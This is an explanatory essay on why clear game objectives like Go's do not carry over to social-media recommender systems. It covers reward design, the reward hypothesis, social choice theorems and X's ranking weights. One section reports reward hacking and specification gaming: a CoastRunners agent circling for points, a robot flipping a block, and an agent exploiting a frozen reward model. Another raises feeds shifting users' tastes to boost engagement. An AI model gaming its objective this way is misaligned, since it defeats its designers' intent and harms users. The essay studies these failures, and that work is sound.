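# From winning games to ranking feeds: how well clear objectives carry over to open-ended social systems

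## What a game supplies that a social feed does not

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself so that later actions score higher. Its best-known successes are in board games. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one. Experts had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away, according to *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning (Plaat, 2026).

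Social media companies also choose a quantity and use machines to increase it. Their recommender systems, the software that selects and orders posts, videos and articles for each user, determine much of what billions of people see each day. Nobody can specify exactly what a good feed is, so the companies optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal. The proxy is usually some form of engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. How much of the success in games carries over to feeds depends first on what a game like Go supplies ready-made to the learning program.

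### How a program learns Go

When a program plays Go, the state is the position on the board. An action is a move, either placing a stone on one of the 361 points or passing. The policy is the rule the program uses to pick an action in each state. In practice, it assigns a probability to every legal move. The reward is the number the program receives after an action. It is zero until the game ends, when it is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

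The objective, the quantity that training should make as large as possible, is the expected sum of rewards over time. (To state a goal this way is to assume that a sum of single numbers can express it, an assumption that the field calls the reward hypothesis.) Since every reward except the final one is zero, the sum is just the outcome of the game. For a policy that wins with probability p,

expected reward = p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

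This rises when p rises and at no other time. Doing better on the objective and winning more often are the same thing.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was trained. A neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a single value v, which estimates how the game will end. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide 800 simulations of how play might continue, and this search produces better move probabilities than the network alone. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends, then scores the final position under the rules as z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (z − v)² and to bring its move probabilities closer to those from the search. The improved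 network then plays the next games.

AlphaZero started from random play and saw no human games. It trained on Go for 34 hours, playing 21 million games, and then won 60 out of 100 games against a version of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, that had trained for three days. The designers had very little to decide about the goal. In chess, they had to choose a value for a draw, and they set it halfway between a win and a loss, as tournament organisers have long done.

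### What a recommender system does

When someone opens an app, the recommender system first gathers candidate items, such as recent posts from accounts the person follows and items similar to those they have responded to before. Models trained on past behaviour then estimate how likely the person is to click on each item, like it, reply to it or keep watching. The system combines these estimates into a score, usually a weighted sum, and shows the items in order of score. It also logs the person's responses, which are used to train the next version of the models. The terms used to describe Go fit this process well enough. The state is what the system has on record about the user and the moment, an action is a choice of items, the policy is the ranking rule, and the reward is whatever the company decides to count. Many feeds rely more on prediction from logs than on reinforcement learning in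 the strict sense. Either way, the company has to choose what to maximise, whereas the rules of Go already define winning.

### From the board to the feed

When a game of Go ends, both players can agree on who won. Scoring takes some preparation when one of the players is a machine. Human players agree on which stranded stones are dead before they count, whereas Silver and colleagues cut off overlong practice games and scored them under the Tromp–Taylor rules, a formal version of the rules that requires no such agreement. An evening on a social feed has no such result. The user may call it time well spent that night and time wasted the next morning, and her partner, the advertisers and the company may each hold another opinion.

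Stefan Riezler (2019), in Heidelberg University's *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, describes the rewards in games as "unambiguous, accurate, and plentiful" and human feedback as often none of these. In his own field, machine translation, users seldom rate anything. A social feed has more feedback to work with, since it accurately logs billions of clicks, but those clicks are still ambiguous because the log entry looks the same whether someone clicked out of interest, out of irritation or by accident.

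A game of Go also ends, and the whole game can be scored at that point. A feed doesn't end, so an engineer has to choose a period over which to measure results, such as a session, a day or a month. The choice matters because a run of posts that keeps someone scrolling tonight may contribute to her deleting the app months later, and a measure that stops at the end of the session records only the scrolling.

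AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go in 2017 with a reward only at the end of each game. Frequent rewards therefore cannot be the whole explanation for why games are easy for machines, at least for board games. Hal Daumé III had emphasized such rewards in *Whence your reward function?* (2016), which was about video games. He argued that designers want people to have fun, so they give frequent small rewards that point the player in the right direction, and that learning would be far harder with a single +1 or −1 at the end. AlphaZero made up for the lack of frequent rewards with practice. It played 21 million games in 34 hours, about 170 a second, and its perfect knowledge of the rules let it compute the position that follows from any sequence of moves. It could also lose practice games with no consequence beyond the use of a little electricity.

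Nobody has a set of rules that predicts how a person will respond to a post, so a company that wants to know how a user would respond to an unusual one must show it to her. Riezler points out that commercial systems avoid this kind of exploration because it means giving users worse results. The logs then contain responses only to what the old system chose to show, but the standard methods for learning from logs need a system that tried enough alternatives. Platforms do run large randomised tests, but each one takes up real people's time, and effects that appear slowly take a long time to test.

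A game's objective can also ignore everything outside the game. A Go program that sacrifices forty stones and wins by half a point has lost nothing that counts. A social feed can affect how long people sleep, what publishers write, how a town argues about its school, and the life of someone who has no account but is the subject of a rumour. The ranking score leaves out these effects unless somebody finds a way to measure them and adds them.

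Play cannot change what winning at Go means, either. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) notes that designers commonly assume a system's actions cannot affect its own task specification. The assumption holds in a closed simulator but fails in the world, where part of the specification is in people's heads. The paper's example is a hypothetical traffic system meant to satisfy drivers' preferences, which can earn a high reward either by giving good directions or by nudging drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach. A social feed is measured by its users' responses, and it also helps to form their tastes. Engagement can go up because the feed serves those tastes better or because it has shifted them towards something easier to serve. The shift can happen without anyone planning it, as long as it raises engagement.

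Finally, a Go player has one goal and the opponent has the exact opposite goal, which is why a single network can play both colours. A feed serves millions of people whose goals differ. People who post want a large audience, while readers don't want to be bored or lied to, and they disagree about what is boring and what is a lie. Someone has to choose weights to combine these goals into one quantity, and no rules specify what the weights should be.

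### The boat and the thirty-seventh move

Even in a game, an exact score can be the wrong objective. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) gives what has become the standard example. Most people who play the boat-racing game CoastRunners think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the race and included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent they trained on the score found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit each target as it came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but its average score was 20 per cent higher than that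 of human players.

The points were a proxy for finishing the race. The proxy caused no problems with human players, because people who play a racing game already want to race, but the agent had only the points to guide it.

Krakovna and colleagues class the points in CoastRunners as reward shaping, meaning extra rewards along the way that make a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best, unless it is potential-based. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns each state a number, such as the distance covered along the course, and rewards the agent only for changes in that number. A boat that circles back to where it began earns nothing for the lap, because the gains and losses cancel (leaving aside any discount on later rewards). In CoastRunners, the boat earned more points on each lap of the lagoon. The fix is simple, but it requires someone to define progress,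 and people disagree about what counts as progress for a feed.

AlphaGo's most famous move also came from optimizing without regard to how people usually do things. Move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues put that move at one end of a spectrum. At the other end they put a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over. The same kind of ingenuity appears across the spectrum, and the cases differ in whether the task was specified correctly. Krakovna and colleagues add that there is no objective way to tell the desirable surprises from the undesirable ones.

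In Go, you can check the result by playing to the end and counting the points. In CoastRunners, the score was misleading, and a person had to watch the boat to notice. If a change to a feed raises the number of replies by a tenth, the extra replies may come from conversations that people are glad they had, or from quarrels. The count is the same either way, and nobody can look at a billion screens to find out which. Better algorithms do not help with this. As Krakovna and colleagues argue, a strong learner can turn a slight error in the specification into an intricate loophole that a weaker one would never have found, a pattern closely related to Goodhart's law.

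### Tasks that come without a reward

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from this gap between games and other tasks. Atari games have a score and board games have a winner. Answering emails or running a business comes with neither, so the objective is available only indirectly, through the intentions of the person who wants the task done. The paper formalizes the problem by removing the reward function from the usual reinforcement learning set-up. The agent still observes and acts, and the user can communicate what they want through a separate channel. A solution is a policy that behaves as the user intends. The environment alone does not determine which policy that is, unlike in Go, where the rules are part of the environment and fix the winner.

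They propose to learn the missing reward. A person gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, a reward model learns from the feedback what the person approves of, and reinforcement learning then maximises the model's output. They prove that a suitable reward function exists whenever acceptable behaviour does. Let H be the set of all acceptable histories, and reward the agent if and only if its history belongs to H. The proof is sound but has little practical use, since anyone who could write down H would already have solved the problem. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether a model can learn such a function from a realistic amount of feedback.

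A learned reward is another proxy. Leike and colleagues reproduce a 2018 experiment in which Ibarz and others froze a reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent on it. The reward model's estimate of the agent's performance kept rising while the agent's actual game score plummeted. The experimenters could see this because Atari games have a real score to compare with the estimate. Someone who trains a ranking system on a model of user satisfaction has no such score to check the model against.

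The proposal assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. That seems right for a single post, which a reader can judge in seconds. It is much more doubtful for the effect of a year of posts on her opinion of her neighbours, and Leike and colleagues list delayed effects among the things that people cannot evaluate unaided. They also consider only one agent and one user. They set aside the questions of whose preferences should count and how to trade one person's against another's as important but out of scope. Anyone designing a feed faces those questions from the start.

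### Ill-structured and wicked problems

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists the features that would make a problem well structured. Such a problem has a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. One can represent the starting point, the goal, every state in between and every legal move, along with whatever the solver may learn on the way. If the problem involves the outside world, the representation captures the effects of actions with complete accuracy. All of this takes a practical amount of computation. An ill-structured problem lacks some of these features. Simon gives the example of an architect designing a house, who starts with no definite test of a good design and no closed list of options; the possible materials include ice and camel hides.

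Simon counted chess as ill structured too, at least over a whole game. The best move exists in principle, but no program could compute it, so programs maximised an approximate evaluation, and the move with the highest score could lose. He concluded that there is no real boundary between the two kinds of problem, and that problems become well structured only when somebody prepares them for a solver. He also concluded that artificial intelligence needed no new kind of process to deal with ill-structured problems. Reed (2016), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, revisited the claim after four decades of research and supported it, but added that the same principles apply differently as problems become more ill structured.

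Chess, one of Simon's two examples, was hard because computing power and good evaluations were in short supply. Programs like AlphaZero have since overcome that shortage, and the definition of a win did not have to change. Designing a house, his other example, still starts without a definite criterion, and a faster computer does not provide one. Designing a social feed starts the same way, but for several million users instead of one client.

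Rittel and Webber (1973) address the number of clients in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, a paper on social policy. In a pluralistic society, they wrote, there is "nothing like the undisputable public good", so it makes little sense to talk of optimal solutions to social problems. They called such problems wicked and listed ten properties of them. For example, a wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no stopping rule, and its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false. No test of a solution is final, and every attempt is a "one-shot operation" because there is no room for trial and error.

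Much of this describes a feed well, but the point about one-shot operations does not. A city cannot build a motorway for one per cent of its residents and remove it after a fortnight, but a platform can do nearly that with a new ranking rule. Such a trial can establish only what the company measures, on those users, in that fortnight. The disagreement about goals is harder to get around. An architect who is unsure what the client wants can keep asking, but when citizens want different things, asking more gives a more accurate picture of their disagreement without resolving it.

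### How fast machines improve when they can check the answer

The difference between goals that a computer can score and goals that it cannot has become more important as machines have improved. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a collection of small turn-based puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player receives no instructions and must work out the controls, the mechanics and what counts as winning. Each level is scored by dividing a human baseline number of actions by the player's number and squaring the result, so a machine that takes 100 actions where a person needs 10 earns 1 per cent. Each game was solved by at least two out of ten people the first time they saw it. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50 per cent.

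By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's model, in which the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The score was 99.9 per cent with an interface that uses OpenAI's own methods for preserving the model's earlier reasoning.

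This result is consistent with the difference between games and feeds, because the goal that the model worked out without being told was already in the game. Every level has a win condition in its code and ends when the player meets it. ARC Prize cautions that the games have closed-ended goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. The foundation's paper on the benchmark names two conditions under which current reasoning models can automate a field of work: the underlying model must know enough about the field, and the field must provide an exact measure of correctness. Large companies have plenty of data about what people do on their feeds, but they lack an exact measure of correctness. A model with Astra's abilities that looked for a feed's win condition would find only the quantity that the engineers had decided to put there.

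## Whether an open-ended goal can be written as a single number

Before a machine can maximise a goal, someone has to express that goal as a number. The reward hypothesis is the claim that this is always possible. Richard Sutton, co-author of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed it in 2004. In his wording, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a scalar (single-number) reward. If he is right, a correct objective for a feed exists and engineers have to find it. Otherwise, some goals can't be correctly expressed as a single number.

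### The case for reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) points out that a single number can combine several objectives by weighting them, trade off short-term against long-term gains, and reflect a taste for risk or a dislike of it. A designer who can't define a good result can still give a machine a reward to maximise by basing it on the feedback of users who recognise a good result when they see one, such as their clicks, thumbs-ups or answers to a later questionnaire.

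"Reward Is Enough", which Sutton co-wrote, has a different main thesis. It argues that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that only wants to stop being hungry has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. Go researchers used to treat openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives, but AlphaZero learned them all from wins and losses. The paper predicts that the same will happen in richer environments with almost any reward. To do really well, an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and build a corporation.

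Even if this thesis is true, it is little help with feeds, because it doesn't address whether a reward can express what the designers wanted. If almost any reward can produce intelligence, a system's intelligence is not evidence that somebody chose a good reward. A system that maximises watch time might learn a great deal about people, including how to persuade them, and it would use all of it to increase watch time.

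### Five conditions on a goal

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the exact conditions a goal must meet for Sutton's claim to hold. It treats a goal as a set of preferences among histories, where a history is the whole sequence of observations and actions up to some point. Because users' responses are uncertain, a ranking rule can lead to many histories with different probabilities, so the preferences must cover gambles as well as certain outcomes. The preferences may belong to a designer who sees things that the learning system does not, as is usual for a feed.

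Their theorem concerns Markov rewards, which depend only on the most recent step. Such a reward, together with a discount on later rewards, can express a goal if and only if the goal meets five conditions. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth is about time.

Completeness requires the goal to compare every pair of outcomes. If one evening on a feed leaves a user well informed but upset, and another leaves her cheerful but no better informed, the goal must rank one evening above the other or count them as exactly equal.

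Transitivity rules out circular preferences. A goal that favours local news over comedy, comedy over politics and politics over local news cannot be turned into scores, because local news would have to score higher than itself.

Under independence, if a documentary is better than a quiz, then a coin toss between the documentary and the weather forecast must be better than a coin toss between the quiz and the forecast. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal with a limit attached can violate this condition. For example, a company might want as many minutes of use as possible, provided that complaints average no more than one per thousand sessions. Ranking A yields 10 minutes per session and one complaint per thousand. Ranking B yields 20 minutes but two complaints, which exceeds the limit, so the company prefers A. Ranking C yields 5 minutes and no complaints. Now the company gives C to a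 random half of its users. Combined with C, A averages 7.5 minutes and half a complaint, while B averages 12.5 minutes and one complaint. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the company now prefers the one with B. Its preference between A and B therefore depends on what the other half of its users see, which independence rules out.

Continuity requires that a better outcome can make up for a small enough chance of a bad one. Suppose a session could be excellent, ordinary, or one in which a swindler empties the user's bank account. There must be some probability of the swindle, perhaps a minute one, at which a gamble between the excellent session and the swindle is exactly as good as the ordinary session. Someone who insists that no chance of a swindle is ever worth a better feed rejects continuity. That position is hard to hold because no filter is perfect. A feed that gave absolute priority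 to avoiding swindles would choose between rankings on that risk alone, however tiny the difference, and would probably end up showing nothing.

The condition on time concerns what happens when the same event comes before two different histories. Write u(h) for the utility of a history h, a number that is higher for better histories. For any first event t, the condition amounts to

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

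where r(t) is the reward for the event and γ(t) is a factor between 0 and 1. The event may add or subtract something, and it may make everything afterwards matter less. At γ = 0 nothing afterwards matters, as when a user deletes the app. But the factor has to be the same whatever follows, so the event cannot reverse the order of two continuations. This is a strong demand on a feed. A football fan may prefer a football clip to a recipe, and after nine football clips she may prefer the recipe.

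Decades of psychology experiments have found that real people violate several of these conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person can behave inconsistently while pursuing a consistent goal. The reply is fair, but if behaviour is an unreliable guide to a person's goal, a company running a feed cannot simply infer that goal from its logs of user behaviour.

### Two slots, two sides

Feeds break the condition on time once variety is a goal. Suppose a designer wants a feed that shows two items in sequence, one from the political left and one from the right, in either order. The state is the slot, and the action is choosing a left or right item. Let the reward for a left item be x_L in the first slot and y_L in the second, and the corresponding rewards for a right item be x_R and y_R.

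| First item | Second item | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | x_L + y_R |
| Right | Left | x_R + y_L |
| Left | Left | x_L + y_L |
| Right | Right | x_R + y_R |

The designer can't make both mixed feeds score higher than both uniform ones. The totals for each pair add up to x_L + x_R + y_L + y_R, and the mixed pair's sum would have to be larger. The designer can still favour one mixed feed. For example, giving 1 point for a left item in the first slot and 1 for a right item in the second gives left-right a total of 2, each uniform feed 1, and right-left 0.

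The example is a political version of one that Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, where an agent with two possible actions must take a different one in each of two states. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each, they proved that some tasks have no Markov reward. In a summary with the same title, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which cannot be determined from its position alone.

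Such tasks are not especially rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. These environments are too small to tell us how large the share would be for feeds, but the trend is worrying for a goal like "any reasonable mix will do", which accepts many feeds that have little in common.

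They also found an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists. The algorithm needs a full description of the environment and a full statement of which behaviours are acceptable, and a feed's designers have neither. They further showed that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both, which is awkward for a company that operates in many countries.

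### Adding memory, and what it costs

There is a simple reply to the two-slot example: let the system remember the first item. If the state in the second slot includes what the first slot showed, the designer can give 1 point when the second item comes from the other side and 0 otherwise. Both mixed feeds then earn 1 and both uniform feeds earn 0. (Treating the pair as a single action would also work, but the system would then have to score pairs instead of items. A thousand candidates make about a million ordered pairs.)

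The reply works in general. Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity together guarantee that every history has a utility. The designer can then define the reward for each step as the change in utility that the step brings about:

reward for a step = u(history including the step) − u(history before it).

When these rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that Sutton's hypothesis then holds trivially. The two-slot problem is therefore an objection to rewards without memory, but it does not refute single-number objectives.

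The reward may now depend on the entire history, and a machine with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Learning also gets harder, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With only two kinds of item, a feed of 20 slots has 1,048,576 possible sequences.

Often a summary of the history is enough. To balance left and right over 20 slots, the system only needs the slot number and a count of the left items so far, which is never more than 20. One tool for keeping such a summary is a reward machine, a small automaton that changes state when relevant events occur. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) describes how adding the automaton's state to the ordinary state makes the reward Markov again. The system can also learn what to remember. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of an agent that should bring coffee only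 if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't yet received it. The agent records which runs led to a reward and which did not, and infers from them what extra information to track.

This is promising for rules like "don't show the same joke twice", but much less so for slow effects on a user's opinions, because nobody knows which features of a year's posts to keep. Go doesn't have this problem, because the final board determines the winner, whatever moves led to it.

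Memory also affects how to interpret feedback. Abel and colleagues cite earlier work finding that the rewards people give tend to depend on an agent's whole policy, not just its current state. For example, a thumbs-down on the fifth cat video may be a reaction to the four before it, and in that case a system that records it as a judgment of the fifth video alone is recording the wrong thing.

### Values that may not share a scale

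Memory does not help with a goal that fails completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) raises this objection, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang. Happiness and justice may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Two experiences may also be incommensurable, meaning that they share no common unit of measurement. The paper's example is a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Chang remarks that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Anyone who writes down a reward assumes that the relevant respect exists.

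The usual answer is that choosing reveals a trade-off. A feed has to put something at the top. If it puts a friend's holiday photos above a report on the town's budget, it has treated the photos as worth at least as much as the report, even if its designers believe the two can't be compared. If the designers don't decide how to weigh one against the other, the ranking still implies a weighting, but one that nobody has examined.

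This is a good argument for examining the weights, but it does not prove that values are comparable. The system's choices don't show that anybody held the matching preferences. Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to test whether two options are comparable. Suppose a user cannot choose between an evening of news and an evening of friends' photos. If she valued them equally, one more good photo would settle it. If she still can't choose with the extra photo, she was not indifferent, and any pair of scores for the two evenings will misdescribe her preferences.

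*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a reply to *Reward is enough*, objects to the single number on more practical grounds. It argues that the learner should receive a vector, a list with a separate score for each objective. One reason is that adding up weighted scores can make it impossible to select some good compromises. Suppose a news-heavy feed scores 10 for information and 0 for enjoyment, a comedy feed scores 0 and 10, and a mixed feed scores 4 and 4. With weight w on information and 1 − w on enjoyment, the mixed feed always gets 4, while at least one of the others gets 5 or more, since 10w and 10(1 − w) cannot both be below 5. No choice of weights will select the mixed feed, even if most users would pick it.

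That example counts against weighted sums, which feeds commonly use, but not against single numbers in general. Score each session by the lower of its two marks and the mixed feed wins by 4 to 0. The new score is still one number, although the system must now keep track of the whole session to compute it, so the cost of memory returns. (If only the long-run averages mattered, the company could toss a coin each evening between news and comedy and average 5 on both, which beats the mixed feed. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether people want balance every evening or only over the year.)

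Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case with absolute priorities, such as "safety first, and enjoyment only to break ties", which in general no single number can represent because they violate continuity. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that dropping continuity leads to utilities with several dimensions. Bowling and colleagues accept that rewards with several dimensions can express more goals than scalar rewards can, but add that these extra goals always violate at least one of their conditions. The dispute is therefore about whether those conditions are requirements of good sense or merely convenient, and the answer may differ from one condition to another. Having no view on how much happiness would make up for a loss of justice doesn't look like a mistake in the way that circular preferences do.

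Separate scores also let the system learn good behaviour for many weightings at once and switch between them when someone's priorities change. A user could then move a slider from "informative" to "fun" without the company having to retrain the system. The feed can still show only one order at a time, so someone must set the slider. Separate scores delay that choice and let the user make it instead of an engineer.

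### One number for many people

So far the goal has belonged to one person, but a feed's objective has to cover the goals of millions. Two results from economics bear on whether a single number can do that.

The more encouraging result is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences among gambles satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, and that the group's preferences do too. He also assumed that if every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, give or take a constant:

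U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

The utilities in this theorem measure how good an outcome is for each person, so the theorem does not by itself justify the weighted sums of clicks in ranking systems. It also leaves the weights open. A person's choices determine her utilities only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. If all of Ann's utilities are multiplied by ten, they describe her choices equally well, but her influence on the total becomes ten times as large. Setting the weights requires comparing Ann's gains with Ben's, and no amount of data on their choices can settle that comparison. A company that simply adds up clicks still makes such a comparison, because it counts a user who clicks fifty times a day fifty times as much as a user who clicks once.

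Some economists reject the assumption that a group's preferences should satisfy independence. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that it ignores whether people get a fair chance. If two equally deserving newcomers want the one free slot at the top of a feed, many people would think it fairer to toss a coin than to give the slot to whoever's name comes first in the alphabet. With equal weights and equal gains, Harsanyi's sum is the same for both methods.

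Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem starts with less information, since each person only ranks the options and does not indicate how strongly they feel. Arrow asked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's order of two options may depend only on how the members order those two. Arrow also called this condition independence, but it has nothing to do with gambles. Finally, there must be no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's. He proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all these demands.

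Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking even when every user has one. Suppose Ann ranks local news first, then comedy, then politics. Ben's order is comedy, politics, local news, and Cara's is politics, local news, comedy. Two of the three prefer local news to comedy, two prefer comedy to politics, and two prefer politics to local news. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no single score can represent them.

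The theorems are compatible because Harsanyi's sum uses information that Arrow excluded. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring how strongly each person feels is not enough to escape Arrow's result if nobody can compare one person's feelings with another's. That comparison makes a single number possible, but it is a moral judgement that the engineers must make themselves or take from someone else. Any method of combining users' rankings must either use information beyond the rankings or give up one of Arrow's conditions. This includes bridging, which ranks items higher when people who usually disagree both approve of them.

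AlphaZero's designers never had to decide how much White's loss should count against Black's win, because nobody needs to rank the results of a two-player zero-sum game for the players as a group. One player's +1 is the other's −1, so a sum with equal weights is zero whoever wins, and there is no result that both players prefer to another.

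## How a feed's objective is built from predicted actions

A feed's engineers have to weigh different outcomes against each other, which AlphaZero's designers did not have to do. Most large platforms do this with a short list of numbers, the weights in the ranking score. X, formerly Twitter, is the most detailed public example. It published part of its ranking code in March 2023, then published the code of a redesigned system in January 2026 and updated that code in May.

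### One request, step by step

In the README for its code, X (2026) describes what happens when someone opens the "For You" feed. The system first looks up the user's recent likes, replies and other actions, the accounts she follows, and the posts it has already served her.

The system then gathers candidate posts, mainly from two places. From a store of recent posts, it takes those by accounts the user follows. It also searches the rest of the platform. For this search, one neural network turns the user's history into a vector (a list of numbers), and a second turns each post into a vector of the same length. The system multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Engineers call this a two-tower model. It is fast because the company can compute the posts' vectors in advance.

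Before scoring posts, the system removes duplicates, old posts, and the user's own posts. It also removes posts the user has already seen, posts from accounts they have blocked, and posts containing words they have muted.

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, then takes in her history and the remaining candidates. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model by the company xAI. For each candidate, it estimates the probabilities of fifteen actions. Eleven of them suggest interest, such as liking the post, replying, reposting, following the author, or dwelling on it. The other four are complaints: marking the post as "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author, and reporting the post. The system combines the fifteen probabilities into a ranking score:

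score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + w₁₅ × P(action 15).

Each w is a weight. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

The system then makes two corrections to the scores. It lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already has a post among the candidates, and it adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The first correction is necessary because the transformer scores each candidate in isolation, which X chose so that a post's score would not depend on which other posts were in the batch. A person's tenth post of the day therefore scores as well as it would without the other nine, and variety has to come from a separate rule. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system, but it kept the rule about repeated authors.

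The system then sorts the posts by score and takes the top ones. A final filter removes deleted posts, spam, gore and repeated branches of the same conversation, and a separate module inserts the advertisements.

If each action earns points equal to its weight, the weighted sum is the expected number of points from showing the post once. A Go program's objective is also an expected number of points, but the rules of Go set the points and the sum covers the whole game, while the feed's score covers only the user's response to a single post.

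### What a reply was worth in 2023

The code that Twitter released in 2023 did not include the weights in its ranking formula. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained in an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the company changes the weights too often to keep them in the code, so it had to publish them separately. He considered them the most important part of the release and said no major platform had made such a formula public before.

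Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the weights that likes, retweets, profile clicks and replies had after an early revision. The other two weights below come from helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a later comparison of the old and new systems.

| Predicted action | Weight | Equivalent in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
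| Retweet | 1.0 | 2 |
| Click through to a profile | 12.0 | 24 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 27 |
| Reply that the tweet's author engages with | 75 | 150 |
| Report | about −369 | about −738 |

Twitter began changing the weights within days of the release. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023), written the week after the release, put a reply at 27 retweets, but in the revised list it is worth 13.5. If both figures are right, Twitter halved the value of a reply soon after publishing it. Narayanan confirms that the company had already updated the file once.

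Only the ratios between weights affect the order, since doubling every weight doubles every score. For the same reason, a score has no meaning outside the ranking. The 2023 code also doubled the score of a paying subscriber's tweet for users who did not follow the subscriber and quadrupled it for users who did. Narayanan warned against concluding that subscribers reached two to four times as many people. The effect on reach depends on the competing tweets and on how users respond, and only Twitter could measure it.

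He was pleased that the 2023 formula gave a heavy weight to negative feedback and did not seem to predict dwelling, or pausing over a tweet while scrolling. He argued that rewarding pauses amplifies trashy content that people can't help staring at even if they would never retweet it. The 2026 system does predict dwelling. It was already on the list of predicted actions in January, when X published the first version of the new README with the same weighted sum. Both versions of the file give each weight's sign but not its size, so the 2023 weights are better for calculations.

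### Two posts

Suppose either of two posts could go at the top of a feed. Post A is a friend's graduation photo, which people tend to like and scroll past. Post B is a provocative remark about a strike. Fewer people like it, but more reply to it, and one viewer in 5,000 reports it.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| P(like) | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| P(reply) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| P(report) | 0 | 0.0002 |
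| Score with a reply weight of 13.5 | 0.185 | 0.621 |
| Score with a reply weight of 1 | 0.060 | −0.004 |

With the 2023 weights, the photo scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185. The remark scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.05 − 369 × 0.0002 = 0.621, so it ranks higher. If the company cuts the reply weight to 1 and changes nothing else, the photo ranks higher. The order flips at a reply weight of about 2.6.

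The predictions are identical in both cases. Even a transformer that made them perfectly accurate could not determine which post belongs on top, because that is a value judgement set by the weights. The penalty for reports is large, but it takes only 0.07 off the remark's score because reports are so rare. With the reply weight at 13.5, the photo would win only if a report subtracted more than 2,550 points.

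### How companies choose the weights

It is hard to know which changes to the weights are improvements, although making a change is easy. According to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an analysis of the published code, X's engineers can set each weight anywhere between −10,000 and 10,000 without deploying new software.

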